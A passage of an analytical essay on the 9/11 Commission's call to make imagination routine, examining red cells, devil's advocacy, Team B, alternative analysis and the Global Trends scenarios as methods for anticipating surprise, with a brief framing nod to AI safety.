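# Making imagination routine after the 9/11 Commission, and what it offers for unprecedented AI failures

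## What the 9/11 Commission found about imagination

On September 11, 2001, nineteen members of the Islamist group al Qaeda hijacked four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died. Congress and President George W. Bush later set up the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States, a ten-member bipartisan panel known as the 9/11 Commission, to find out why the government had neither foreseen nor stopped the attacks. The Commission went through 2.5 million pages of documents, interviewed about 1,200 people and reported in July 2004. It concluded that the most important failure was one of imagination, and that government had to find a way to make imagination routine.

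Several kinds of methods now serve that purpose, some of them older than the Commission. Intelligence agencies staff units to argue against the accepted view. Planners write contrasting scenarios of the future, analysts follow step-by-step procedures meant to expose their assumptions, and officials rehearse crises in tabletop exercises. People who work on the safety of advanced AI have adopted most of these methods because many of the failures they worry about have not happened yet, so there is no record of them to learn from. It is still unclear how well the methods work. The Commission's evidence is a good place to start examining that question, partly because it fits the phrase "failure of imagination" less neatly than one would expect.

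### Four kinds of failure

*Foresight—and Hindsight*, the eleventh chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, sorts what went wrong into failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management.

Policy failed because the government had one set of tools for individual terrorists (trial and punishment) and another for hostile states (sanctions, reprisal, deterrence, war), and al Qaeda fit neither category. Officials under both Bill Clinton and George W. Bush regarded an invasion of Afghanistan, where the group had its sanctuary, as practically inconceivable, and no interagency meeting ever formally considered one. As for capabilities, the government pursued al Qaeda with the institutions it had used at the end of the Cold War. For example, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian command that guards the continent's airspace, watched for threats coming from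 overseas. A December 1998 memo illustrates the management failure. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, wrote "We are at war" and asked everyone to spare no resources. The head of the National Security Agency believed the memo applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials thought it was addressed to everyone else.

The 9/11 Commission Report discusses two problems under imagination. The first was recognizing the scale of the threat. Before September 2001, al Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans, and senior officials had not settled whether the group was a nastier version of familiar terrorism or something new. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, put that question to Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, in a note on September 4, 2001. He asked her to picture the day after an attack, but even he wrote of hundreds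 of dead Americans, and the attacks a week later killed thousands. Intelligence agencies usually bring such disagreements into the open by writing a National Intelligence Estimate, which is their formal joint judgment. They wrote one on terrorism in 1995. Their 1997 update mentioned Osama bin Laden in only three sentences and did not mention al Qaeda, and they produced no other estimate on terrorism before the attacks.

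The second problem was the method of attack, an airliner used as a missile. The commissioners analyze this problem in the most detail, and the rest of their argument about imagination depends on it.

Not everyone ranks imagination first among the failures. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) found no "single point of failure" and no "silver bullet" that would have let the agencies predict or prevent the attacks. It found ordinary failures to run important processes, follow through on operations and share data, including some that took no imagination to avoid. Between January and March 2000, for instance, some 50 to 60 people read at least one of six CIA cables about the travel of two future hijackers, but the agency did not get the two onto a watchlist until late August 2001. The CIA's *Joint Response to OIG Report*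 objected that the inspector general had picked his facts selectively and misunderstood the constraints on the officers involved. In *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?*, an exchange of letters (Zegart, Rovner and Long, 2006), the political scientist Amy Zegart argues that the agencies suffered an "adaptation failure" after the Cold War, which left them unprepared for terrorism.

These diagnoses are compatible with the Commission's, since its members also blamed management and outdated institutions. The ranking of the four failures remains in dispute. The commissioners give no way to weigh them against each other, so their decision to put imagination first is best read as a judgment by people who had seen much of the record.

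### The case of aircraft as weapons

The commissioners used "failure of imagination" to mean that officials did not take seriously, or did not work through, a kind of attack that several people had already thought of.

The idea of using a plane as a weapon had a long history. The 9/11 Commission's endnotes mention Samuel Byck, who tried to commandeer a plane at the Baltimore-Washington airport in February 1974 to crash it into the White House. In early 1995 Abdul Hakim Murad, who had plotted to bomb airliners out of Manila, told Philippine authorities that he and an accomplice had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In August 1998 the intelligence agencies heard that a group of Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center. A security official at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) thought this improbable because the Libyans had no aircraft with the necessary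 range, and the FAA closed the file in September 1999 after failing to corroborate the report. Another uncorroborated tip, from a source who walked into an American consulate in East Asia, concerned a plane loaded with explosives and a US city. Congress's intelligence committees had already examined this history in their Joint Inquiry. Its *Final Report* (2002) says that such information had been arriving since at least 1994, but that the intelligence agencies produced no specific assessment and the government did not respond collectively.

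Three times, officials went further and turned the idea into a scenario, a description of a course of events that could happen, with no claim that it will.

The first was in 1998, when Clarke chaired a paper exercise, in which officials talked through events without moving any aircraft. In the scenario, terrorists seized a Learjet at an Atlanta airfield, packed it with explosives and took off to attack a target in Washington. Clarke asked officials from the Pentagon, the FAA and the Secret Service what they could do. The Pentagon officials said they could scramble aircraft from Langley Air Force Base but would need rules of engagement from the president, and there was no mechanism for getting them. The exercise ended without a clear resolution, but it was rather successful as a way of discovering problems, since it found a specific gap that someone could have closed. Nearly three years later,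 however, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17*, the official protocols for a hijacking were still based on the assumption that there would be time to work through the FAA and NORAD chains of command.

Clarke's scenario was also limited in that the Learjet was only a way of delivering a bomb. A trial attorney at the Justice Department got closer to what happened. In March 2000 he wrote a 34-page memo, apparently on his own initiative, on the law of shooting down aircraft. In it he pointed out that a fueled Boeing 747 could by itself destroy virtually any building in the world.

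In August 1999 the FAA's civil aviation security intelligence office summarized the threat of a hijacking by bin Laden's followers. One of the few principal scenarios it identified was a "suicide hijacking operation." The analysts judged this unlikely because it would offer no opportunity for dialogue, which they expected al Qaeda to want in order to win the release of Omar Abdel Rahman, the "Blind Sheikh," and other prisoners. They called it an option of last resort.

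The reasoning follows from its premise, which had some basis. In December 1998, President Clinton's daily intelligence briefing included a report that bin Laden was involved in planning a hijacking to free Rahman. The analysts seem to have applied the motive behind this one reported plot to al Qaeda hijackings in general. The 9/11 Commission observes that intelligence analysts could have helped clarify what kind of dialogue, if any, al Qaeda wanted, but the CIA wrote no assessment of possible hijacking scenarios, so the premise remained in place. In 2001, after new reports of a hostage plot, the FAA sent airlines a circular about a possible hijacking to free prisoners, as the Commission recounts in an earlier chapter. On the morning of the attacks, the protocols were still designed for a traditional hijacking.

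The third scenario came from NORAD. Someone proposed that a 2001 exercise, Positive Force 01, include a hijacked airliner from overseas crashing into the Pentagon. The planners dropped the idea early because they considered it too unrealistic and too great a distraction from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea. This episode is weaker evidence of failed imagination than it looks, though people often cite it as the plainest case. According to CBS News' *Military Mulled Terror Plane Drill*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ran the exercise to practice what national military leaders would do if they lost the Pentagon's operations centers, and the airliner was one of several proposed ways of losing them. If the planners had accepted the proposal, the crash would have been largely background to a test of command. A news summary on OODA Loop also describes other NORAD drills in the two years before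 the attacks in which hijacked airliners were used as weapons, with the World Trade Center as one imagined target.

The commissioners wrote that the possibility was "imaginable, and imagined." In their view, the difficulty came afterward, in developing the scenarios, testing them and finding a way to act on one.

A list like the one above also misleads, because it leaves out everything else that officials were reading. Hindsight bias is people's tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it. The 9/11 Commission opens its chapter with a warning about this from Roberta Wohlstetter, the historian of Pearl Harbor, who wrote that a signal is always crystal clear after the event but "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings" before it. Clarke testified that he thought a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands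 of warnings, and probably hundreds of thousands.

This seriously weakens any claim that a particular report should have stood out, but it weakens the criticism of the FAA paper less. By 1999 suicide attacks were already a principal tactic of Middle Eastern terrorists, and al Qaeda had used truck bombs against two American embassies the year before. An analyst who knew nothing of September 11 could have asked why hijackers from such a group would need to negotiate.

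### The four steps, and what was missing at each

After Pearl Harbor the intelligence agencies spent decades on methods for warning of a surprise attack, mostly with the Soviet Union in mind. The commissioners spoke to several leading practitioners and found that nearly all versions of the method share four elements:

1. Think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack.
2. Identify telltale indicators connected to the most dangerous possibilities.
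3. Where feasible, collect intelligence on those indicators.
4. Adopt defenses that deflect the most dangerous possibilities, or at least trigger an earlier warning.

An indicator is an observable sign, chosen in advance, that a scenario is beginning to happen. The order of the steps matters because analysts have to work out a possible plan of attack before they can choose signs of it, and choose the signs before anyone can collect intelligence on them. The 9/11 Commission then goes through the four steps and describes what the government failed to do about aircraft.

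At the start of the chain, the CIA's Counterterrorist Center never analyzed how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon, whether hijacked or filled with explosives, and it did no red-team analysis, which means working out a plan or threat from the adversary's point of view. The inspector general's team independently reached the same finding, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Ten Findings CIA Inspector General's Report 9/11*. The commissioners think red-team analysis would soon have shown that al Qaeda needed someone willing to die and able to fly a large jet, which terrorists had never had. The FAA analysts who listed scenarios asked whether al Qaeda would want to carry out such an attack, whereas red-team analysts learn what an attack requires by trying to plan it.

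The indicators then follow from the requirement. If the plot needs pilots, the signs to watch for are possible terrorists training to fly large jets or trying to buy advanced flight simulators. The center did not draw up a list of such indicators.

Without a list of warning signs, nobody asked intelligence collectors to look for them, and the government missed two pieces of information in the summer of 2001 that would have matched. On July 10 an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote to headquarters that an "inordinate number of individuals of investigative interest" were taking civil aviation training in Arizona. According to the Joint Inquiry, he suspected that bin Laden was sending students to the United States to build up a cadre for future terrorist activity. He recommended that headquarters compile a list of aviation schools, contact them, discuss his theory with the intelligence agencies and consider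 seeking visa information on foreign applicants. Headquarters did none of this before the attacks. In August FBI agents in Minnesota detained Zacarias Moussaoui, a French national whose behavior at a flight school had aroused suspicion. Tenet heard about him in a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly," but the news had no effect on warning. The acting director of the FBI did not hear about the arrest until September 11.

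The Phoenix agent is evidence that the government did have imaginative people. Working alone in a field office, he came up with something very close to the indicator that the Counterterrorist Center never wrote down, but his headquarters had nothing to match it against.

Neither the intelligence agencies nor the aviation security experts analyzed the system's defenses as a whole. The FAA reacted to specific, credible threats and did not look for general weaknesses. The 9/11 Commission lists changes that seriously examining a suicide hijacking could have suggested, including hardened cockpit doors, longer no-fly lists, air marshals on domestic flights and a warning to crews that they might face a different kind of hijacker from the one they had trained for. Most of these would have helped against other hijackings too, so the case for them did not depend on guessing the plot.

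The commissioners concluded that the methods did not fail; "they were not really tried." They made one important exception, for the analysis of al Qaeda's efforts to get chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Elsewhere, the warning system had deteriorated. A 1992 study for Robert Gates, then the director of central intelligence, had recommended strengthening the official in charge of warning, but the commissioners were told that its proposals languished under his successors. Responsibility for warning of terrorism passed to the Counterterrorist Center, where an analytic group of 30 to 40 people spent most of its time on questions about collecting intelligence. The center set up a branch for strategic assessment in July 2001, but the branch's new chief did not report for duty until September 10.

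Because the warning methods were "not really tried," the attacks don't show whether they work. The commissioners believed that a red-team analysis would "soon" have brought out the need for pilots. This is plausible, but they were writing in 2004 and already knew about the pilots. Their choice of example also reflects hindsight. The 1995 estimate had named the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street, power grids, sports arenas and civil aviation as points of vulnerability. A center following the four steps in earnest would have had to think through attacks on all of them and develop a set of indicators for each. Flight training would have been one indicator on a long list, and most people who matched it would have been training only because they wanted to be pilots.

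### What the Commission asked for

"Imagination is not a gift usually associated with bureaucracies," the 9/11 commissioners wrote, and they called it crucial to find "a way of routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination." Readers have attached many proposals to that sentence, but the text that follows it is fairly modest. The Commission presents the gaps at the four steps as suggesting "possible ways to institutionalize imagination," and the tools it names are red-team analysis, indicators, intelligence collection and defenses.

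In this chapter, the commissioners do not call for red cells, the standing units that an agency tells to challenge accepted views and propose threats others have not considered. The CIA set up its Red Cell just days after the attacks, almost three years before the report. Nor do the commissioners prescribe alternative futures, sets of contrasting scenarios built from the same drivers and uncertainties, which planners had been writing for decades. Congress required "alternative analysis" across the agencies in the intelligence reform law of December 2004. All of these may be good ideas, but the evidence for them has to come from somewhere other than the Commission.

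Rovner and Long (2005–2006) make a more damaging complaint in *The Perils of Shallow Theory*, which is that the Commission's recommendations were not tied to its diagnosis. The commissioners described a failure in how people thought, then proposed to change who reports to whom. Their best-known recommendation was for a single national director of intelligence. Rovner and Long also worried that calls for more imagination, combined with rapidly growing budgets, would make it harder to rank threats. An essay from the Hoover Institution likewise finds that the main reforms in the 2004 law did not necessarily follow from the lessons of the attacks, though its author thinks some of them were needed anyway. In *Evolution of Intel Reform*, a participant's account, the basic questions behind the law are how much central managerial authority the system required and where in the government to put it,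 and none concerns imagination.

The commissioners found four kinds of failure, and a stronger central manager is a reasonable response to the one they called management. Such a manager might have fixed the sort of problem Tenet's memo illustrates. The mismatch between finding and remedy is specific to imagination, which they ranked as the most important failure but did the least to address.

Scholars of surprise attack had long been pessimistic that even a better-matched remedy would work. Richard Betts argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable, and Ephraim Kam later held that improving analysis would bring only marginal gains in warning. Richard Posner, a federal judge who wrote the first full-length study of the reform movement, accused the Commission of neglecting this literature, according to the Hoover Institution. Rovner and Long accept Kam's estimate but conclude that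 a marginal improvement in analysis is still better than a costly reorganization.

The phrase itself is also odd. Bougen and O'Malley (2009) point out in *Bureaucracy, Imagination and U.S. Domestic Security Policy* that bureaucracy stands for formal responsibility, expertise, prescribed procedure and supervision, while imagination involves experiment and invention. They grant that practical pressures brought the two together after 2001, but a government that combines them has to decide where one ends and the other begins. An official who must submit a surprising threat every month may start writing them to a formula. This objection applies less to the four steps than to the phrase, because only the first step calls for much invention. Bureaucracies are reasonably good at keeping a list of indicators, assigning someone to collect intelligence on it and checking cockpit doors.

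### Two tests

While the Commission was at work, American intelligence agencies were coming to terms with the opposite mistake. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, they had judged that Saddam Hussein possessed chemical and biological weapons, and he did not. *Travails of Intelligence Assessment* (2005) compares the failed imagination of 2001 with what one could call the "fertile imagination" about Iraq, and traces much of the second to officials who had already decided on regime change. *The homeland security dilemma* makes a similar complaint about domestic security, where it finds an "imagination of failure," with policy built around attacks that are extremely unlikely to strike any given person. Brookings' *The 9/11 Commission Report*, congressional testimony on the Commission's findings, calls for more imagination but reminds the members that good intelligence work also takes judgment,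 common sense and walking the beat.

So a method has to raise possibilities that people would otherwise have missed, not just produce more ideas, and it has to let readers tell evidence from speculation and the likely from the merely possible. The second requirement takes analytic discipline, which means keeping claims traceable to evidence, weighing alternatives, stating likelihoods, and leaving a record that someone can check later.

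The 1999 FAA paper does better on these two tests than its reputation suggests. The analysts listed the scenario, said how likely they thought it was and gave their reason in writing, which is why the commissioners could identify the faulty premise five years later. But no reader questioned that premise in time. The Joint Chiefs' exercise planners, who rejected NORAD's airliner scenario, left little to examine beyond the words "too unrealistic." Clarke credited his worry about aircraft more to Tom Clancy's novels than to any warning from the intelligence agencies. A novel can do very well on the test of new possibilities, but it doesn't help an official decide which of a hundred thousand warnings to act on.

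## Contrarian units inside intelligence agencies

Analysts in the CIA's Counterterrorist Center recalled that before the attacks they did no alternative analysis, the agencies' general term for work that tests or departs from an accepted view. They "did not have the luxury to do so," according to an account reproduced on the blog Isegoria. A red cell is meant to give a few people that luxury by taking them off daily reporting and making disagreement their job.

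### The CIA Red Cell

Around midnight on September 12, 2001, George Tenet called in his chief of staff and Jami Miscik, a senior manager of the CIA's analysts. He told them to "tell me things others don't" and to make senior officials uncomfortable. Miscik and two senior analysts set up a contrarian unit the next morning. Paul Frandano, who co-directed it for its first four years, recalled that they weren't doing their job if they weren't annoying the agency's senior analysts.

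Tenet did not want terrorism specialists in the unit. Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on such units, says in *Red Team*, a public Council on Foreign Relations interview, that it began with six or seven people, none of them experts on terrorism. He thinks specialists know their subject in great detail but are the least likely to see another way of framing it. The group did include one Middle East specialist, along with junior and senior analysts, someone from the National Security Agency and a CIA case officer. Miscik wanted them to put the agency's existing reporting together differently. Carmen Medina, a senior CIA analyst, thought the early unit was too white and too male, and so was probably missing how people in the developing world saw things. That would have been a weakness in a group whose early papers included "The View from Usama's Cave."

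For about a year the unit wrote only about terrorism. Mark Henshaw, a former member, says in WORLD's *Red Cell insider* that Tenet then told it to take the same approach to everything the agency covered. Public accounts don't make clear who chooses the topics. Zenko says the CIA tries to match the papers to the president's schedule and upcoming diplomacy, because nobody in the White House reads a provocative memo about a problem that isn't worrying them yet.

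The Red Cell differs from an ordinary analyst's office mostly in who has to agree before it publishes. A line analyst follows a country or a subject, sometimes for decades, and writes what the agency calls authoritative analysis of the political scene before an election, the likelihood of an event or a long-term trend. Colleagues in other offices and agencies review the important drafts. Red Cell analysts move between subjects, write about three pages and can publish over an expert's objection. Henshaw describes how this feels to someone who has studied a subject for 20 years and ruled out a possibility long ago, then finds that Red Cell analysts have presented it to a policymaker without clearing it with him.

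The label on the unit's papers matters a great deal because no expert has vouched for their contents. A box on the first page says that the aim is "to provoke thought rather than to provide authoritative assessment." The CIA's Red Cell issued one such paper, *If Saddam Should Accept Exile*, on March 18, 2003, the day after President George W. Bush gave Saddam Hussein 48 hours to leave Iraq. The paper considers that Saddam might feign acceptance to gain time, send a double abroad in his place or leave a trusted surrogate in charge. It suggests a take-it-or-leave-it offer with a plane waiting. It implies that real exile is unlikely (it would "confound expectations") but gives no probability.

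In this paper, at least, the analysts assigned to challenge accepted views took for granted that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, the most consequential mistaken judgment of the period. They worried about a surprise attack with such weapons, about who would control the secret stocks if Saddam left, and about a successor who might revive the program. Another paper, still classified, may have questioned whether the weapons existed. But this one shows that contrarian analysts can be inventive about what an adversary will do next and still share the most important premise.

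The unit outlasted Tenet, who left in 2004, and it was still working in September 2021. Its present size and standing are not public.

### What managers said against it in 1974

The CIA had considered something similar a generation earlier. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, two days after American intelligence agencies had jointly judged that major hostilities remained unlikely. William Colby, the CIA's director, told Henry Kissinger that the agencies' work had to include "an automatic challenge" to the consensus. His staff experimented with assigning a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view at a meeting of China analysts. In November 1974 they circulated a study of how to make the role permanent, with options ranging from a temporary challenger to an office as large as the one that oversaw national estimates.

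Most of the managers interviewed opposed having an outsider write an opposing paper. They thought analysts and their supervisors should question judgments at every stage. They also thought an outsider would drift toward extreme positions, and that everyone would know the person was playing a part. One official asked what policymakers could do with the opposing view except worry about it, when the agencies had no reason to believe it. Philip Mudd, a deputy chief of the Counterterrorist Center after September 11, raised the same question about the Red Cell's work. He recalled that he didn't object to what it wrote, but would ask, "So what exactly do you want me to do with this?"

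In February 1975, Colby's staff sent him a compromise in which a senior officer would act as devil's advocate only on papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or likely to do serious damage if wrong. Colby left no record of a decision, and the idea lapsed. The 1974 study had noted that managers were most willing to accept the versions least likely to have a real effect, an observation that applies to any such scheme.

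Israel created a devil's advocate office in its military intelligence after the 1973 war, yet Hamas still surprised the country in October 2023. One failure in fifty years is weak evidence about the office's average value, but it shows that a permanent contrarian unit is not enough to prevent surprise attacks.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

Experiments support part of what the managers said. Devil's advocacy looks best when compared with no organized dissent at all. In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986), David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had small groups work on a business case. Some groups sought consensus. In others, some members had the job of criticizing a proposal, or two sides argued from opposite assumptions. Both kinds of organized conflict led to better recommendations and brought out better assumptions than consensus did, but the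 consensus groups were more satisfied and keener to go on working together. In a 1990 meta-analysis of such experiments, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy also did better than relying on an expert's advice alone.

Devil's advocacy works less well than sincere dissent. In *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologists Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of assigned advocate. The group did not know what the first advocate believed, knew that the second disagreed with the position she was arguing, and knew that the third agreed with hers. The sincere dissenter stimulated more and better thinking than any of them. Because the group knew that the third advocate believed her own argument, her weaker effect seems to come from the assignment itself. In a companion study the same year, Nemeth and colleagues found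 that hearing a devil's advocate could lead people to think up further support for the view they already held.

These were short sessions among people with no stake in the outcome, whereas intelligence analysts argue for years about subjects they know well. Still, the results fit the 1974 complaint. But an agency can't order sincere dissent. In another interview with the Council on Foreign Relations, Zenko describes military staffs who work side by side for 16 to 20 hours a day, where challenging the plan means challenging everyone in the room. People tend to keep their doubts to themselves in that setting, which is why a commander might want an outside team.

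The Red Cell falls somewhere between the two conditions. Tenet wanted what Henshaw calls the loose cannons, people who already thought differently, and that should help. But they also had to produce dissent on a schedule, and it is hard to sincerely hold so many new dissenting opinions. CIA's *Iraq* (2003), a paper on how to handle an Iraqi surrender, is Red Cell Report Number 103, dated February 15, 2003. If the numbering started at one, the unit had been producing about six numbered reports a month, besides a separate series of special memoranda.

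### Team B

Choosing people who sincerely disagree carries its own risk because somebody has to choose them. In 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, asked for a competing analysis of Soviet strategic weapons. CIA director William Colby put the board off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed. In 1976 three "A" teams of government analysts and three "B" teams from outside worked from the same classified information. The B teams on Soviet air defenses and missile accuracy worked constructively and without publicity, and few people remember them. The name "Team B" now refers to the third team, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, which took on the much broader question of what the Soviet Union wanted.

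In *Team B Intelligence Coups*, the argumentation scholar Gordon Mitchell (2006) treats that exercise as a debate in which one side broke the rules. He reports that most of Team B's members were military hard-liners, and several had belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger, a pressure group. They spent much of their effort attacking the methods behind a decade of earlier estimates, and members leaked secret material to the press before the exercise was over. Sidney Graybeal, a CIA official, watched mid-level analysts face Pipes and the veteran arms negotiator Paul Nitze, and compared the match to a high school football team playing professionals. Stansfield Turner, who later directed the CIA, thought the CIA side had also moved to an extreme, in self-defense.

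The B team gave more weight to supposed Soviet intentions than to evidence of capabilities, which led to some strange reasoning. It found no sign that the Soviets could detect submarines without sound, yet argued that they might already have deployed a system to do so. It also expected perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but there were only 235. Most of the harsh verdicts that Mitchell quotes come from CIA officials, who were hardly neutral, but the bomber forecast was wrong regardless of their opinion.

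The two quieter exercises succeeded, which suggests that the format was not at fault. Unlike them, the third had a panel that leaned one way and a question too vague for evidence to settle. After September 11, Bush administration officials who found the agencies' assessments of Iraq too cautious set up a Pentagon cell, modeled on Team B, to re-examine links between terrorist groups and their sponsors. A group like this can raise possibilities that the regular analysts neglected, but the officials who set it up already believe those possibilities, so it does little to widen the range of views they hear.

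### The suspected Syrian reactor

A narrower question gave better results. In April 2007 Israeli officials showed the Bush administration photographs of a building at Al Kibar, in the Syrian desert, that looked very much like North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked Bush to bomb it. A CIA-led task force agreed that it was a reactor, but after Iraq nobody wanted to rely on one group's judgment. Zenko's *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence*, which draws on interviews with senior officials, reports that the agencies gave the evidence to two other groups that had not worked on the case.

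One was a private analyst with a security clearance, assigned to make the case for a reactor. He saw the images without being told where the building was, and within days he told the agencies that its design was North Korean. The other was a team of senior CIA weapons analysts. Michael Hayden, the agency's director, told them to prove that the building was something else. They spent a week considering whether it was for chemical weapons or missiles, or was even a vanity project of President Bashar al-Assad. Hayden recalled that the alternative with by far the most evidence was that someone had built a fake reactor.

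Officials took great comfort from the team's failure to find a good alternative explanation. How much comfort it justified depends on how likely the team was to find one if it existed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials were already 90 percent sure the building was a reactor, and that a team like this fails nine times in ten when the building is a reactor and three times in ten when it isn't. The failure should then raise their confidence to about 96 percent. If the team would fail nearly as often either way, its failure should barely change their confidence. A true explanation can also sound absurd. Saddam had got rid of his chemical and biological weapons but still behaved in ways that left others unsure whether he had them. The analysts seem to have been right about the Syrian building, which the International Atomic Energy Agency later judged was very likely a reactor.

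Bush decided not to bomb the building. Hayden had high confidence that it was a reactor but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons program, since nobody had found a plant for separating plutonium or any work on a bomb. Zenko credits the red teams with helping Bush decide. But by his own account, the president's main concern was the risk of another preemptive attack on a Muslim country, and the red teams had confirmed what the task force already believed. They made officials more certain of a fact, which is valuable, but it's not clear that they changed the decision. Israel destroyed the building that September.

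### What the 2004 law requires

Section 1017 of the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* gave the new director of national intelligence 180 days to establish a process, and to make a person or office responsible for ensuring that the agencies conduct "alternative analysis (commonly referred to as 'red-team analysis')" of the information and conclusions in their products. The director then had to report to the two congressional intelligence committees. The 9/11 commissioners used "red-team" to mean working out a plan from the enemy's side, but Congress used it more loosely, so that any serious attempt at another reading of the evidence would count.

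The duty applies only "as appropriate," so the agencies decide when it applies. The section does not require an agency to keep a red cell, produce a certain number of contrarian papers or show them to policymakers. A neighboring provision, now in the U.S. Code, has reviewers check whether finished products include alternative analyses, again "where appropriate." Congress thus required a procedure and made someone responsible for it. That is more than Colby got, and it leaves a record that someone can audit, but an agency could comply by adding a paragraph of alternatives to a paper whose conclusion nobody seriously doubts.

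The presidential commission on Iraq's weapons reported three months after the law passed. According to the Arms Control Association's summary, it found that the agencies had become lax about red-teaming, questioning assumptions and considering other hypotheses. The Red Cell had worked throughout the period before the war and had written about Iraq. Having a separate office to challenge assumptions evidently did not make the line analysts more skeptical. It may even have let them feel that someone else was doing the questioning, although there is no direct evidence of that.

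The Department of Homeland Security looked for contrarians outside its own staff. Its Analytic Red Cell program, which John Mintz described in the Washington Post in *Homeland Security Employs Imagination* (2004), invited the thriller writer Brad Meltzer and other outsiders to think up attacks. By 2007 the department was also consulting Sigma, a group of science-fiction writers. Such people are good at thinking of things that officials don't. There seems to be no public record of which of their ideas were new to the department, or of what it did with them.

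### Unwelcome findings and misread papers

The FAA had a red team that produced evidence instead of ideas. From 1995, its six or seven security experts tried to get weapons and explosives past airport screeners, and consistently succeeded. They reported the weaknesses, but the FAA did little to make the airlines fix them. In *Red Team*, Zenko blames the agency's leadership for ignoring the results. Better screening might not have stopped the September 11 hijackers, because the rules let passengers carry knives with blades under four inches. But a government that ignores demonstrated security failures is unlikely to act on a speculative memo.

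Zenko's main condition for a successful red team is that the boss wants the results. An American agency working on Syria once asked him how to red-team its campaign there. When he went through the conditions the method needs, the officials realized that their leaders would not tolerate the challenge, and they didn't go ahead. That was probably better than holding the exercise for show, which would have let officials say that their plan had survived scrutiny. Henshaw says that opponents will try to neuter a red cell that has no senior protector, and that this has happened at the CIA.

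Familiarity does some of the same damage. Richard Haass, who interviewed Zenko for the Council on Foreign Relations, suggested that a unit with "red" in its name marginalizes itself, because readers know in advance that it will disagree. Zenko conceded that people had become used to the Red Cell. The stamp used to keep readers from mistaking speculation for a finding also makes the paper easier to dismiss.

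The Red Cell stamp means much less to readers outside the CIA. In August 2010 WikiLeaks published a Red Cell paper from that February on what would happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. The paper cited real cases, such as that of the Pakistani American David Headley, then speculated that allies might become less willing to help detain and interrogate suspects. Within a day, some coverage presented this thought experiment by a handful of analysts as the agency's position. The Press Herald reported that America had long been an exporter of terrorism "according to a secret CIA analysis." The blog post emptywheel's *New Wikileak* carried the headline "CIA Admits US Exports Terror," although its author found the paper tame. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Secret’ CIA memo on WikiLeaks is not very revelatory* (2010) was more accurate, comparing the paper to the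 musings of a Washington think tank and quoting the unit's stated purpose.

### Whether a red cell has changed a decision

Zenko counts the analyses before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan among the successes of red teaming. Several groups independently estimated the chance that bin Laden was there, and published accounts put their figures between about 40 and 95 percent. President Barack Obama ordered the raid anyway. The estimates showed him how uncertain his advisers were, as analytic discipline requires, but they don't seem to have changed his decision.

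Of the Red Cell warnings in the open record, the surrender paper of February 2003 came closest to mattering. Drawing on Appomattox, Versailles and the occupation of Japan, the paper warned that the fighting might end before the coalition was ready. It advised letting ordinary Iraqi soldiers surrender with some dignity, to prevent "festering resentment" and perhaps to recruit them for the new order. In May the occupation authority dissolved the Iraqi army, a decision many people later blamed for feeding the insurgency. It is not known whether anyone who made that decision had read the paper.

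Outsiders can't do much better than this, because the sample is small and lopsided. The CIA has released a handful of Red Cell papers, and those dated from January 22, 2003 (CIA's *Saddam's Eleventh Hour Options*) to March 18 (the exile memo) all concern Iraq. WikiLeaks added a couple from 2010. Nearly everything else comes from people who founded the unit, worked in it or interviewed those who did. Mudd and Medina show that insiders can be critical, but no insider has published a list of the unit's ideas that notes which were new, which came true and which anybody used.

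## The Global Trends scenarios compared with what happened

Most of the Red Cell's papers are still secret, so outsiders can't tell how often the unit was right. But the National Intelligence Council, the small group that manages the American intelligence agencies' joint estimates, made some of its longer-range work public. Between 1997 and 2021 it released seven editions of Global Trends, an unclassified report on the world over the next 13 to 20 years. All but the first included alternative futures, and several of the years they describe have now passed.

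### How the council built the reports

The first edition, the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2010* (1997), has no named scenarios. It drew on conferences that the council and a research institute at the National Defense University held in the fall of 1996 with academics, journalists, business people and officials. Participants discussed alternative scenarios, but the council printed only what it thought most likely, explaining that sharp breaks with the past are rare and that it was not trying to forecast surprises.

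The next edition, the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2015* (2000), added four scenarios, and the council kept using scenarios from then on. It also consulted more widely, holding six seminars on five continents for the 2004 edition. For *Global Trends 2025* (2008), it circulated drafts online and heard from hundreds of people. In the *Foreword* to the 2021 edition, the council's staff mention conversations with high school students in Washington and civil society organizations in Africa.

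By 2021 the staff began with drivers, the large forces they expected to shape events: demographics, the environment, economics and technology. They chose these partly because there is enough data to project them with some confidence. They then worked out how societies, states and the international system might respond, which is less certain because it depends on what people decide. Finally they picked a few key uncertainties and wrote scenarios based on different ways these might be resolved.

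The National Intelligence Council's *Scenarios for 2040* builds five futures, which it calls "illustrative," from three uncertainties: how severe the shared global challenges become, how states and other actors engage with the world, and what states put first. In Renaissance of Democracies, A World Adrift and Competitive Coexistence, problems worsen gradually and the rivalry between the United States and China dominates. Separate Silos and Tragedy and Mobilization both follow from much more severe global shocks. Even if each uncertainty had only two possible outcomes, there would be eight combinations, so the real future could easily fall outside the five.

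### The 2000 edition, from workshops to text

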